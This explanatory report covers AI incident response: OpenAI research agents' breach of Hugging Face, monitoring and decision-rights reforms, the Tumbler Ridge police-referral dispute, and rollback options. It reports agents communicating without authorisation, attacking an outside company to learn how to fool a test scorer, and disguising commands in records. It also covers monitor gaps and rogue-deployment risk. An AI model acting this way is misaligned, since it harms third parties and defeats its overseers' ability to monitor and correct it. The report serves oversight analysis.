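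OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened, telling Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public a day later. Most of the delay came earlier, when staff had evidence but did not see its importance. The breach began 46 days after the first unauthorised internet access, 14 days after the June alert and less than six days after responders had opened a security incident. Better software alone would not have closed the 14-day gap, because the gap followed a decision by people who had already investigated the alert.

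### Shutting down the research model

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, played a smaller part. On 21 July, OpenAI called the research model a "pre-release" model, which raised concerns that it would soon be released. A week later, the company said it had never intended to release the model, and that it had deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it.

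The technical report gives a more detailed chronology. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using this family of models and locked its weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and others derived from it. On 29 July, a day after the public update, staff discovered one more saved version from the same family and shut it down.

The leftover version had little traffic, and OpenAI reports no harm from it. But OpenAI took nine days from the discovery on 20 July to find it, even though it was giving the incident its full attention by then. Research groups save many versions of a model during training, so a company that wants to withdraw one needs an up-to-date list of every copy and who is using it.

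OpenAI also paused some training of newer models while it strengthened its research systems. At the end of August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

### OpenAI's new rules for responding

OpenAI identifies several problems with its response. The agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety incident and security incident. Understanding it took expertise from several teams, including those working on security, safety and alignment (making models act as their developers intend). The company also had software to monitor models' chains of thought but had not been running it on these tests.

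It already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. To centralise its response, OpenAI is adding a protocol for misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. The protocol will include:

- triggers graded by severity, covering attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to defeat other companies' security
- a procedure for assessing and escalating alerts from monitoring software and concerns from employees
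- a list of the teams that have to take part in a response
- clear authority to pause tests, isolate systems, notify those affected and approve a restart

The first item would have made a difference in May because it would have required escalation for unauthorised communication between agents. The last item addresses the unclear authority in many published safety frameworks.

OpenAI lists the protocol under the heading "Changes made" but describes what it "will" do, so much of this was a promise as of August. The company was also still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing.

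OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors now alert security and research staff, and OpenAI's goal is for them to do so within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts go to people on call around the clock. If they cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

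Under the new rule, a test stops unless somebody can show that the alert is false, whereas in June the test carried on unless somebody decided to stop it. If a rule like this had covered the alert of 19 July, staff would have had to pause the tests by about 13:03 UTC, even if the notification had taken the full half-hour. That was an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets.

It is less clear that the rule would have stopped the test on 27 June. The alert that day was accurate, but the responders might still have called it a false positive because they had traced it to a legitimate test. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to define a false positive as an alert about something that did not happen, rather than one that somebody can explain. The company would also have to keep false alarms rare, because staff who have to pause expensive research several times a week for nothing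 will probably dismiss alerts more quickly.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the monitor's success on the same incident is weak evidence that it would catch a different one. The alert would also have come more than a week after on-call staff investigated the June alert and let the test continue, and it would have helped only if the people receiving it had acted differently than the on-call staff had.

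OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training by trial and error and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The requirement also covers all other tool use by its most capable models. This corrects a basic weakness, since OpenAI had monitored most of its internal coding agents but not the tests in which it had deliberately removed safeguards.

### What outsiders could check

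OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, with help from AI agents that they said were often unreliable.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much activity OpenAI had overlooked. Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many wrote openly in their chains of thought about what they were doing, and some recognised that it was outside their task. A person or program reading even a small sample of this text would have had a good chance of noticing.

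The accounts differ on why the agents attacked. In July, OpenAI said they were trying to steal the answers to the test. This fitted Hugging Face's report, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with such tests. METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other, but believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The agents therefore attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's blog post of 26 August gives a similar explanation and adds that its scorer did not make this check.

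The motive matters for monitoring because an agent trying to fool a scorer has a reason to tamper with records. METR and Redwood found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the records they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records. But if agents can alter the logs that monitors rely on, a company could miss an incident even with every alert in place.

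METR and Redwood did not investigate how OpenAI's staff responded. The period OpenAI set for their investigation, 26 June to 13 July, included the 27 June alert, but OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for improvement were out of scope. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's account of what the on-call staff knew and why the test continued.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say they disclosed every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that some of their decisions about wording and redactions were influenced by a worry that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms and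 then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

The criticism is fair where it concerns incident response. METR and Redwood had enough access to correct the public explanation of the agents' motives, which is a good sign that their work was independent. But an air accident investigator would also interview the crew, and no outsider has published an equivalent account of the decisions on 27 June and 5 July.

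Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also points out that OpenAI left out the prompt, the written instructions it gave the agents. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI told the agents to stay inside the test environment. Forlini found OpenAI's report notably less technical than Hugging Face's, with no code and none of the agents' messages, though OpenAI published some of those messages in its blog post the same day. The missing prompt is the more serious omission, because a test's wording may affect how agents behave and other developers could learn from it.

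Hugging Face had been more forthcoming than OpenAI from the start. It disclosed the intrusion within three days of its end and published a detailed technical timeline in late July. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the agents. Disclosure was easier for Hugging Face because it was the victim and had detected the attack itself. OpenAI had to explain its own mistakes, and its review was still under way when Hugging Face published the timeline.

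### Monitoring at other companies

OpenAI was probably not the only developer with gaps. Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, METR assessed the internal agents of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessment concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The agents at OpenAI did something close to this a few months later. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during tests.

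The most detailed outside criticism of a company's monitoring concerns Anthropic. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. In "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report" (October 2026), METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

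METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report, and these led it to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't judge these examples for themselves. METR's reason for thinking the risk low is also temporary, because each new generation of models tends to be more capable.

Anthropic had admitted some weaknesses itself. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reproduces a contents list that includes a case in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic also conceded its models may understand its monitoring better than its researchers believe they do. A model that knows where the gaps are could avoid detection. This was less of a danger at OpenAI, where agents discussed their plans in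 text that nobody was reading.

In October, Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access as its employees. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomed the step but doubted that six people could audit such a company. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Such access could still let outsiders see whether staff act on alerts, a question METR and Redwood were not asked to examine at OpenAI.

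### Anthropic's three bugs

An incident can go unrecognised when there is no clear alert, as Anthropic's slow response to a more ordinary problem shows. In August and September 2025, three faults in its computer systems made its Claude models give worse answers. As far as anyone knows, the faults did not make the models dangerous. Warnings came mainly from customers, as they may when a model's behaviour becomes subtly harmful.

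The first fault appeared on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began complaining early that month, but their complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual mix of feedback. Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August, about three weeks after the fault appeared.

Two more faults appeared on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributes requests among its servers made the first fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, that fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, 20 times the original share. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them to the change.

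Anthropic began installing a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after it appeared. The company reversed the change that caused the second fault on 2 September, and dealt with the third in stages between 4 and 12 September. Its public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault appeared.

The company gave several reasons for the delay. Its regular tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three faults produced different symptoms on different systems, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules that protect customers also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to find and reproduce.

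OpenAI's difficulty in 2026 was almost the reverse of Anthropic's. Anthropic's engineers had a vague collection of complaints and no obvious cause, while OpenAI's responders had a clear alert, access to the agents' records and a correct explanation of where the activity came from. More sensitive tests would have helped Anthropic, but OpenAI mostly needed staff to share what they had seen and a rule that made them stop.

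Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous checks on the systems customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. In April 2026, though, it published another post-mortem after prolonged complaints about its coding tool, Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

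## Who decides when staff and leaders disagree

Anthropic's engineers took weeks to recognise that their models had a problem, but OpenAI recognised a problem quickly in June 2025, when its software flagged a ChatGPT user's conversations about gun violence. Employees read the conversations, and some reportedly wanted to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not contact the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in and around a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Victims, their families and the province are now suing OpenAI, and they disagree with the company about who made the decision not to contact the police and why.

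### Decision rights in an incident

A decision right is the authority to make a particular choice. Companies do best to assign these rights action by action, because the right person to pause a test may be the wrong person to withdraw a product. For each action, staff need to know who may take it alone, whom that person must consult, who can overrule them and what happens if nobody answers. Marlow, the invented developer, might settle on these rules:

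| Action | Who may take it | Whom they must consult | Who can overrule them | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a test | Any on-call employee | Nobody | The incident commander | The test stays paused. |
| Block a subject | The incident commander | A safety adviser | The chief technology officer | After 15 minutes, the commander goes ahead. |
| Withdraw a model | The chief technology officer or a named deputy | The incident commander and a lawyer | The chief executive | After an hour, the incident commander may withdraw it temporarily. |
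| Report a user to the police | The head of investigations | A lawyer and an outside specialist in violent threats | The chief executive, in writing | After four hours, the head of investigations decides without the advice. |

Consulting people is different from needing their consent. Marlow's lawyer can advise against withdrawing a model but can't prevent it. In practice, though, responders often wait for a reply before they act, so anyone on the list who is asleep can block an action. The time limits in the last column are meant to prevent this.

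The first three rules make it easier to stop something than to keep it running. If an employee pauses a test for no good reason, Marlow loses a few hours of research, which is usually a minor loss. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts, adopted after the Hugging Face incident, follows similar reasoning.

There is no such safe default when a company decides whether to report a customer to the police. The company can't take back a mistaken report the way it can restore a model it withdrew by mistake, and waiting can also do permanent harm if the customer is about to attack someone. Somebody has to judge each case, so it matters who has the final say.

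### What happened in June 2025

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described how the company had handled the user's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but did not refer it to the police because the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

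The ban left OpenAI believing the user had gone, but she had opened a second account. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return missed her, and the company discovered the account only after her name became public. Banning a person from a product also does little about the danger they may pose to others.

On 10 February 2026 the shooter killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and finally herself. Another 27 people were injured (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*). In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian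 town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

The Wall Street Journal revealed the disagreement inside OpenAI, and The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises its report. About a dozen employees discussed conversations that a user had with ChatGPT over several days. Some thought the conversations pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police.

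Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April 2026, and on 2 September another thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, also sued. The September plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators were overruled by its global affairs team, which handles public relations, public policy and political relationships under Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original decision or that investigators report to him. Bond (2026) quotes both sides at length in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*.

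The accounts compare as follows:

| Question | OpenAI | The Wall Street Journal | The September plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did staff want? | Reviewers considered a referral. O'Leary's letter mentions no disagreement. | Some of about a dozen employees urged managers to tell the police. | The investigations team found a credible threat and recommended telling the police. |
| Who decided? | Lehane was not involved, according to Kwon. | Senior management | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
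| Why was there no referral? | The conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk. Public relations played no part. | The paper quotes OpenAI's explanation about the threshold. | Executives put the company's reputation first. |

The plaintiffs make their claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove first-hand. Kwon's denial is specific, and nobody has published evidence that contradicts it, so for now there is little reason to accept the claim.

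But Kwon's denial doesn't settle who made the decision, and he names nobody in the statements Bond quotes. He does explain that the investigators and the legal department both report to him. If an investigator wanted to call the police and a lawyer objected, the disagreement would probably reach Kwon or someone close to him, and an investigator who lost would have to appeal to someone above Kwon. An investigator could therefore feel blocked even if nobody from public relations ever saw the case.

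OpenAI did let junior staff ban accounts. In a statement quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, it described a small trained team with that authority. If The Wall Street Journal is right, reviewers could remove the user from ChatGPT but had to persuade senior managers before anyone warned the police. That division is defensible, since the police can do far more to a person than OpenAI can. But it also means the people who knew the conversations best didn't have the final say on the more important question of whether to warn the police.

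### What the courts may establish

OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits heard in British Columbia. In September it asked the California court to dismiss them, arguing that they concern the province's police, schools, mental-health treatment and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province sued in California on 21 September and argued in November that its case should stay there because the most important evidence, including records of OpenAI's internal review, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

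On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the user's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had asked to keep them sealed, partly on privacy grounds, but the judge noted that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. She allowed narrow redactions, including of advice on making weapons (CityNews, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The court is due to release the documents on 8 December.

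Readers will then be able to judge how alarming the conversations were. According to Global News, the American magazine Mother Jones has already reported that OpenAI banned the first account over talk of attacking a famous real shopping mall. If so, the user had named a target, which makes OpenAI's interpretation of "credible" look stricter. She later attacked a school, which a warning about her might have helped protect, even though a warning to guard the mall would not have.

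The conversations can't show who overruled whom. To find out, the plaintiffs need the internal records from June 2025 that show what the investigators recommended, who responded and what reasons they gave.

The cases also rest mainly on a legal duty that no court has applied to an AI company. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, a commentary on the province's complaint, counts 38 Tumbler Ridge cases in the California court and traces their main argument to *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. It held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone has a duty to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge what the patient says, while OpenAI's reviewers read text from a stranger. However, OpenAI's specialists studied this user's messages closely enough to ban her.

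The province also accuses OpenAI of "negligent undertaking", arguing that the company publicly took on the job of detecting threats and referring them to the police, and then did it carelessly. If courts hold companies to their voluntary safety commitments, executives will find those commitments harder to ignore, but their lawyers may also advise them to promise less.

### How OpenAI changed its rule

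Some of the changes seem to have begun before the shooting. O'Leary wrote in her letter of 26 February that OpenAI had brought in mental-health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria. The company now accepts that a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under the new protocol.

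If OpenAI had the new criteria by late 2025, it could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned under the old ones. O'Leary mentions no such review. A company that lowers a threshold after its staff have called it too high has good reason to review the cases it previously let pass. The review would have taken little work compared with monitoring every new conversation, because staff had already identified the worrying cases and argued about some of them.

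O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated system's sensitivity. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out these promises, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

In April, OpenAI described its process more fully in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026):

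1. Software flags a conversation or account.
2. A trained reviewer reads it in context and may dismiss it, ban the user or escalate it.
3. Investigators examine the most serious cases, using structured criteria to assess the risk.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to others.

OpenAI kept the words "imminent and credible" but changed what evidence can satisfy them. This probably helps investigators, who no longer have to find a date and a place in the conversation. Better criteria should reduce disagreements, but the hardest ones will remain, and OpenAI still doesn't publicly identify who makes the final decision in step 4 or what an investigator can do if that person refuses.

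On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It is also giving ChatGPT the ability to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence, and may suspend users who keep returning to the subject, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

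### Why the threshold is hard to set

Very few people who write about violence go on to commit it, so even careful reviewers will mostly report people who would not have harmed anyone.

Suppose a developer's software flags a million users, 100 of whom would carry out an attack. Reviewers recognise 90% of the attackers and wrongly suspect 5% of everyone else. They therefore refer 90 attackers and 49,995 other people, so only about 1 in 560 referrals is right.

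The same calculation is easier to extend using odds. Before the review, the odds that a flagged user is an attacker are 1 to 9,999. Reviewers are 18 times as likely to suspect an attacker as a non-attacker (90% divided by 5%), so their suspicion multiplies the odds by 18, to about 1 to 556. Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times as common it is among attackers as among other flagged users.

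Suppose investigators then check whether the users flagged by the first review have described getting hold of a weapon. Among these users, 60% of the attackers have done so, compared with 1% of the others. Such a description multiplies the odds that a user is an attacker by 60, to about 1 to 9. If the company refers only people who meet both tests, about one in ten of those referred is an attacker, but the company now misses 46 of the 100 attackers.

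| Invented rule | Attackers referred | Other people referred | Share of referrals that are right | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review only | 90 | 49,995 | 1 in 560 | 10 |
| Better reviewers, who wrongly suspect only 0.5% of others | 90 | 5,000 | 1 in 57 | 10 |
| First review, then evidence of a weapon | 54 | 500 | 1 in 10 | 46 |
| Lower threshold, which catches 97% of attackers and 15% of others | 97 | 149,985 | 1 in 1,550 | 3 |

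Better reviewers improve decisions without missing more attackers. Requiring more evidence spares far more innocent people but misses many attackers who leave out the decisive detail. OpenAI's old approach had this weakness if reviewers expected a user to mention a target, a means and a time, because someone planning an attack has little reason to tell a chatbot all three.

Who has the authority to decide can change how readily a company calls the police, even if its written threshold stays the same. Suppose an investigator and an executive judge each case separately, and each recognises 80% of attackers and wrongly suspects 10% of other users. If both must agree before the company calls the police, they refer 64% of attackers and 1% of other users. If either can call alone, they refer 96% of attackers and 19% of other users. These figures assume that the two people make independent mistakes.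 They would often make the same mistakes because they read the same conversation, so the real difference would be smaller. Giving an executive a veto would still make referrals rarer, as would requiring approval from more people.

OpenAI made about 200 referrals in a quarter, far fewer than the 50,000 in the example, so its process must be much more selective or start from far fewer flagged users. Outsiders can't tell whether the process is more accurate without knowing how many of the people OpenAI reported were dangerous and how many dangerous people it failed to report. OpenAI may never learn the second number, since it doesn't hear about most violence.

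The arithmetic is a good argument for having a threshold but a weaker defence of the June 2025 decision. The odds of 1 in 10,000 describe an average flagged user. By the time a dozen employees are discussing one account, and some of them want to call the police, they have already set aside nearly all the harmless cases. The odds for that account were surely much higher, though nobody outside OpenAI can calculate them. The calculation requires knowing how many other accounts caused a similar debate and how many of their users never hurt anyone.

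### Privacy and the cost of a miss

After the shooting, Michael Geist, who studies internet law at the University of Ottawa, warned against rushing to make companies report more conversations. He argued in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that people would not want Google to monitor and report on their emails, and he sees little difference between an email and a chat. The sociologist Mike Zajko said that AI companies already hold large amounts of sensitive information and have wide discretion over it, so mandatory reporting would worsen an existing problem.

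Their concern is strongest for people in distress. Someone who has violent thoughts but no intention of acting on them may benefit from describing them, and may stop if a stranger could read the description and call the police. A lower threshold for calling the police could drive away some of the people who most need help. Geist's comparison with email is less convincing when a company already scans conversations and has humans read the worrying ones, because the user has already lost some privacy. The company still has to decide what to do with what it has read.

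A police referral can deprive someone of liberty as well as privacy. In one case that OpenAI cited as a success, a Brazilian farmer allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies, as Rijo recounts. The referral may have saved the child's life, but it may also have led to a man being jailed over a conversation that looked different in full. Sending the police both sides of a conversation would let them judge its context, but would also disclose more of it.

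A referral prevents an attack only if the police can act on it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* reports that police in Tumbler Ridge already knew the user had mental-health problems, and that they had once removed guns from her home and later returned them. A call from OpenAI might have given them a reason to act again, or it might have added to what they knew without changing what they did.

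If police in the invented example stop one in four of the attackers they hear about, the first rule requires about 2,200 referrals to prevent one attack, and the rule that adds evidence of a weapon requires about 40. Many people would accept 40 police enquiries, most of them unnecessary, to prevent a mass shooting, but far fewer would accept 2,200, especially if officers arrive armed. Whether a rule is acceptable therefore depends heavily on what the police do with a report, and a company controls very little of that.

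OpenAI has options short of calling the police. It could ask an outside specialist in violent threats to read a conversation without the user's name attached. It could watch more closely for a banned user's return. Since July 2026, according to Constantin, it has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. These steps would not have replaced a referral in an urgent case, but they could have given staff more evidence in a doubtful one.

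All of OpenAI's changes remain voluntary, as The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) stresses, and the company can reverse them. Eby has asked for a single national threshold at which AI companies must alert the authorities. The federal government's proposed digital safety law, Bill C-34, is broader. It would impose a duty on chatbot companies to act responsibly, including by preparing crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

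The Department of Justice Canada's legal review, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. A parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses on 19 November, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026), so the bill is some way from becoming law.

### When the chain of command is blocked

Employees who think their managers have made a dangerous mistake can sometimes report it to someone else. At Anthropic, reports that the company may have broken its Responsible Scaling Policy normally go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a way to send reports that implicate the officer to one or more directors instead. It also promised to let staff report anonymously and to protect them from retaliation.

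Staff can also bypass an oversight body if they are able to start a test without asking it. In 2024, The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India in 2022 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a panel the two companies had set up to review releases. Microsoft at first denied this and later confirmed it.

Employees can also go outside the company. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing certain staff for telling the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The protection covers staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give whoever made a report monthly updates, and share reports with directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses a director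 or officer of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person.

These protections would probably not have helped an OpenAI investigator in June 2025, even if SB 53 had been in force. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage, in one of a few specified ways, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon. An attack by one person with a gun doesn't fit that definition, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter killed or injured 35 people, which is below the threshold. OpenAI had also broken no clear legal duty by staying silent, so the investigator would have had no obvious breach to report.

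A process like Anthropic's might not have helped much more at OpenAI, because staff use it to report that someone has broken a policy. OpenAI's leaders may well have followed their own policy, which set a high threshold. The employees who objected thought the threshold had produced the wrong answer in this case, but if the leaders followed the policy, there was no violation to report.

A monthly update is also far too slow for an employee who fears that a user will attack someone this weekend, though it is reasonable when investigators are examining a pattern of misconduct.

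Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". He wants an independent authority over the companies. Such an authority could set a threshold and check afterwards whether companies followed it, but it would struggle to rule on each urgent case in time.

For those cases, a company could create a quick appeal. At Marlow, any two investigators who disagreed with a refusal to call the police could send the case to an outside specialist, who would have to decide within 24 hours. The chief executive could reverse that decision only by giving reasons to the board. Requiring two investigators would keep one anxious employee from appealing every case. The company would still make some wrong referrals and miss some attackers, but an executive who wanted to overrule the investigators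 would have to do so by name, and the directors would hear of it within days.

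## Runbooks and the means to roll back, restrict or shut down a model

When an executive orders a model withdrawn, how quickly engineers can do it depends on what they have built and practised beforehand. In April 2025, OpenAI took about 24 hours to replace a faulty version of GPT-4o. In June 2026, after the US government restricted a new Anthropic model, at least one customer lost access within five hours. Public access returned more than two weeks later.

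### What responders can change

Most people use a model through its developer's servers, either in an app or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Since every request passes through these servers, the developer can change how the model behaves for all of these users at once.

The table lists the main options, roughly from mildest to most drastic. The speeds are estimates based partly on the incidents described below. Developers rarely publish who must approve each step, so the last column gives the rules at Marlow, the invented developer.

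| Action | Likely speed | Side effects | Who approves it at Marlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model's standing instructions | Minutes to hours | May only hide the problem, or cause a new one | The incident commander |
| Tighten filters | Minutes to adjust an existing filter, days or weeks to train a new one | Blocks harmless requests | The incident commander |
| Remove tools, such as web browsing | Minutes to hours | Breaks tasks that need the tool | The incident commander |
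| Limit users | Minutes for a known account, much longer for a group that is hard to identify | Cuts off innocent people | The on-call investigator for one account, the incident commander for a group |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Hours to a day | Loses improvements and brings back old faults | The chief technology officer or a named deputy |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | Breaks products that depend on the model | The chief technology officer or a named deputy |

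The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message. Changing it requires no new training, so this is often the quickest thing to try. But such changes are easy to get wrong, and xAI blamed one for Grok's remarks about South Africa in 2025. Responders should therefore try even an emergency change on a small share of conversations first.

Many filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, in which the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Responders could widen such a margin during an incident, but doing so would also block more legitimate work.

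Removing tools matters most with agents. An agent without internet access can still write a bad plan, but it can't carry it out online. Restricting who can use a model works only if the developer can tell users apart. An investigator can suspend one suspicious account in minutes but may have no way to identify every user who is under 18 or of a particular nationality.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

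All of these actions require the developer to control the servers. Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own computers without sending the developer anything. They can also train away its safeguards and pass on copies. The developer can take down its own files, ask other websites to do the same and publish a safer version, but it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues excluded such models from their response plan because most of the restrictions they discuss would be unenforceable.

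Theft causes the same problem, and a stolen model can endanger other models. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, someone leaks a powerful model, and people use it to find ways around the filters of a competitor's more capable model. The competitor can't repair its filters fast enough, so it withdraws its model completely. It considers keeping the model available to a few trusted customers but decides against it because attackers could break into their accounts.

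A developer that releases a model's weights therefore has to do its safety work beforehand. OpenAI gave an example in its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts regularly grade AI companies. To estimate the worst that outsiders could do with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released, OpenAI trained the model to be good at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. It did not do this for GPT-5.5, whose weights it has not released. That distinction is reasonable as long as OpenAI can restrict GPT-5.5 quickly and nobody steals its weights.

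### Deployment corrections

When O'Brien and colleagues published their plan in September 2023, they found very little public work on what to do if a released model turned out to be dangerous. They used the term "deployment corrections" for the whole range of restrictions, from banning one user to destroying the model, and described four stages for using them:

1. Prepare. Staff work out what could go wrong, set triggers, write a response plan and agree on backup arrangements with customers.
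2. Monitor and analyse. Staff watch for trouble, investigate alerts and escalate the serious ones.
3. Execute. Staff judge how severe the incident is, alert the authorities, contain the harm and fix the cause.
4. Recover and follow up. Staff test the repair, decide whether to restore the model, inform customers and review what happened.

In the second stage, staff sort alerts into real incidents, false alarms and "benign positives", which are accurate alerts about activity the company has approved, such as a security test. The last category is useful, but it can lead staff to dismiss unapproved activity. OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have treated the alert of 27 June 2026 as a benign positive, although the company had approved only the test, not the agents' message board. Before closing such an alert, a responder should check that the approved activity explains everything it shows.

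The third stage separates containing an incident from fixing it. If a user is designing a dangerous virus with a model's help, closing the account may contain the incident. If the user has already circulated the design, containment has failed, but the developer still has to stop the model from helping the next person. That repair may require new training and a lot of testing, so responders may have to keep a temporary restriction in place for weeks.

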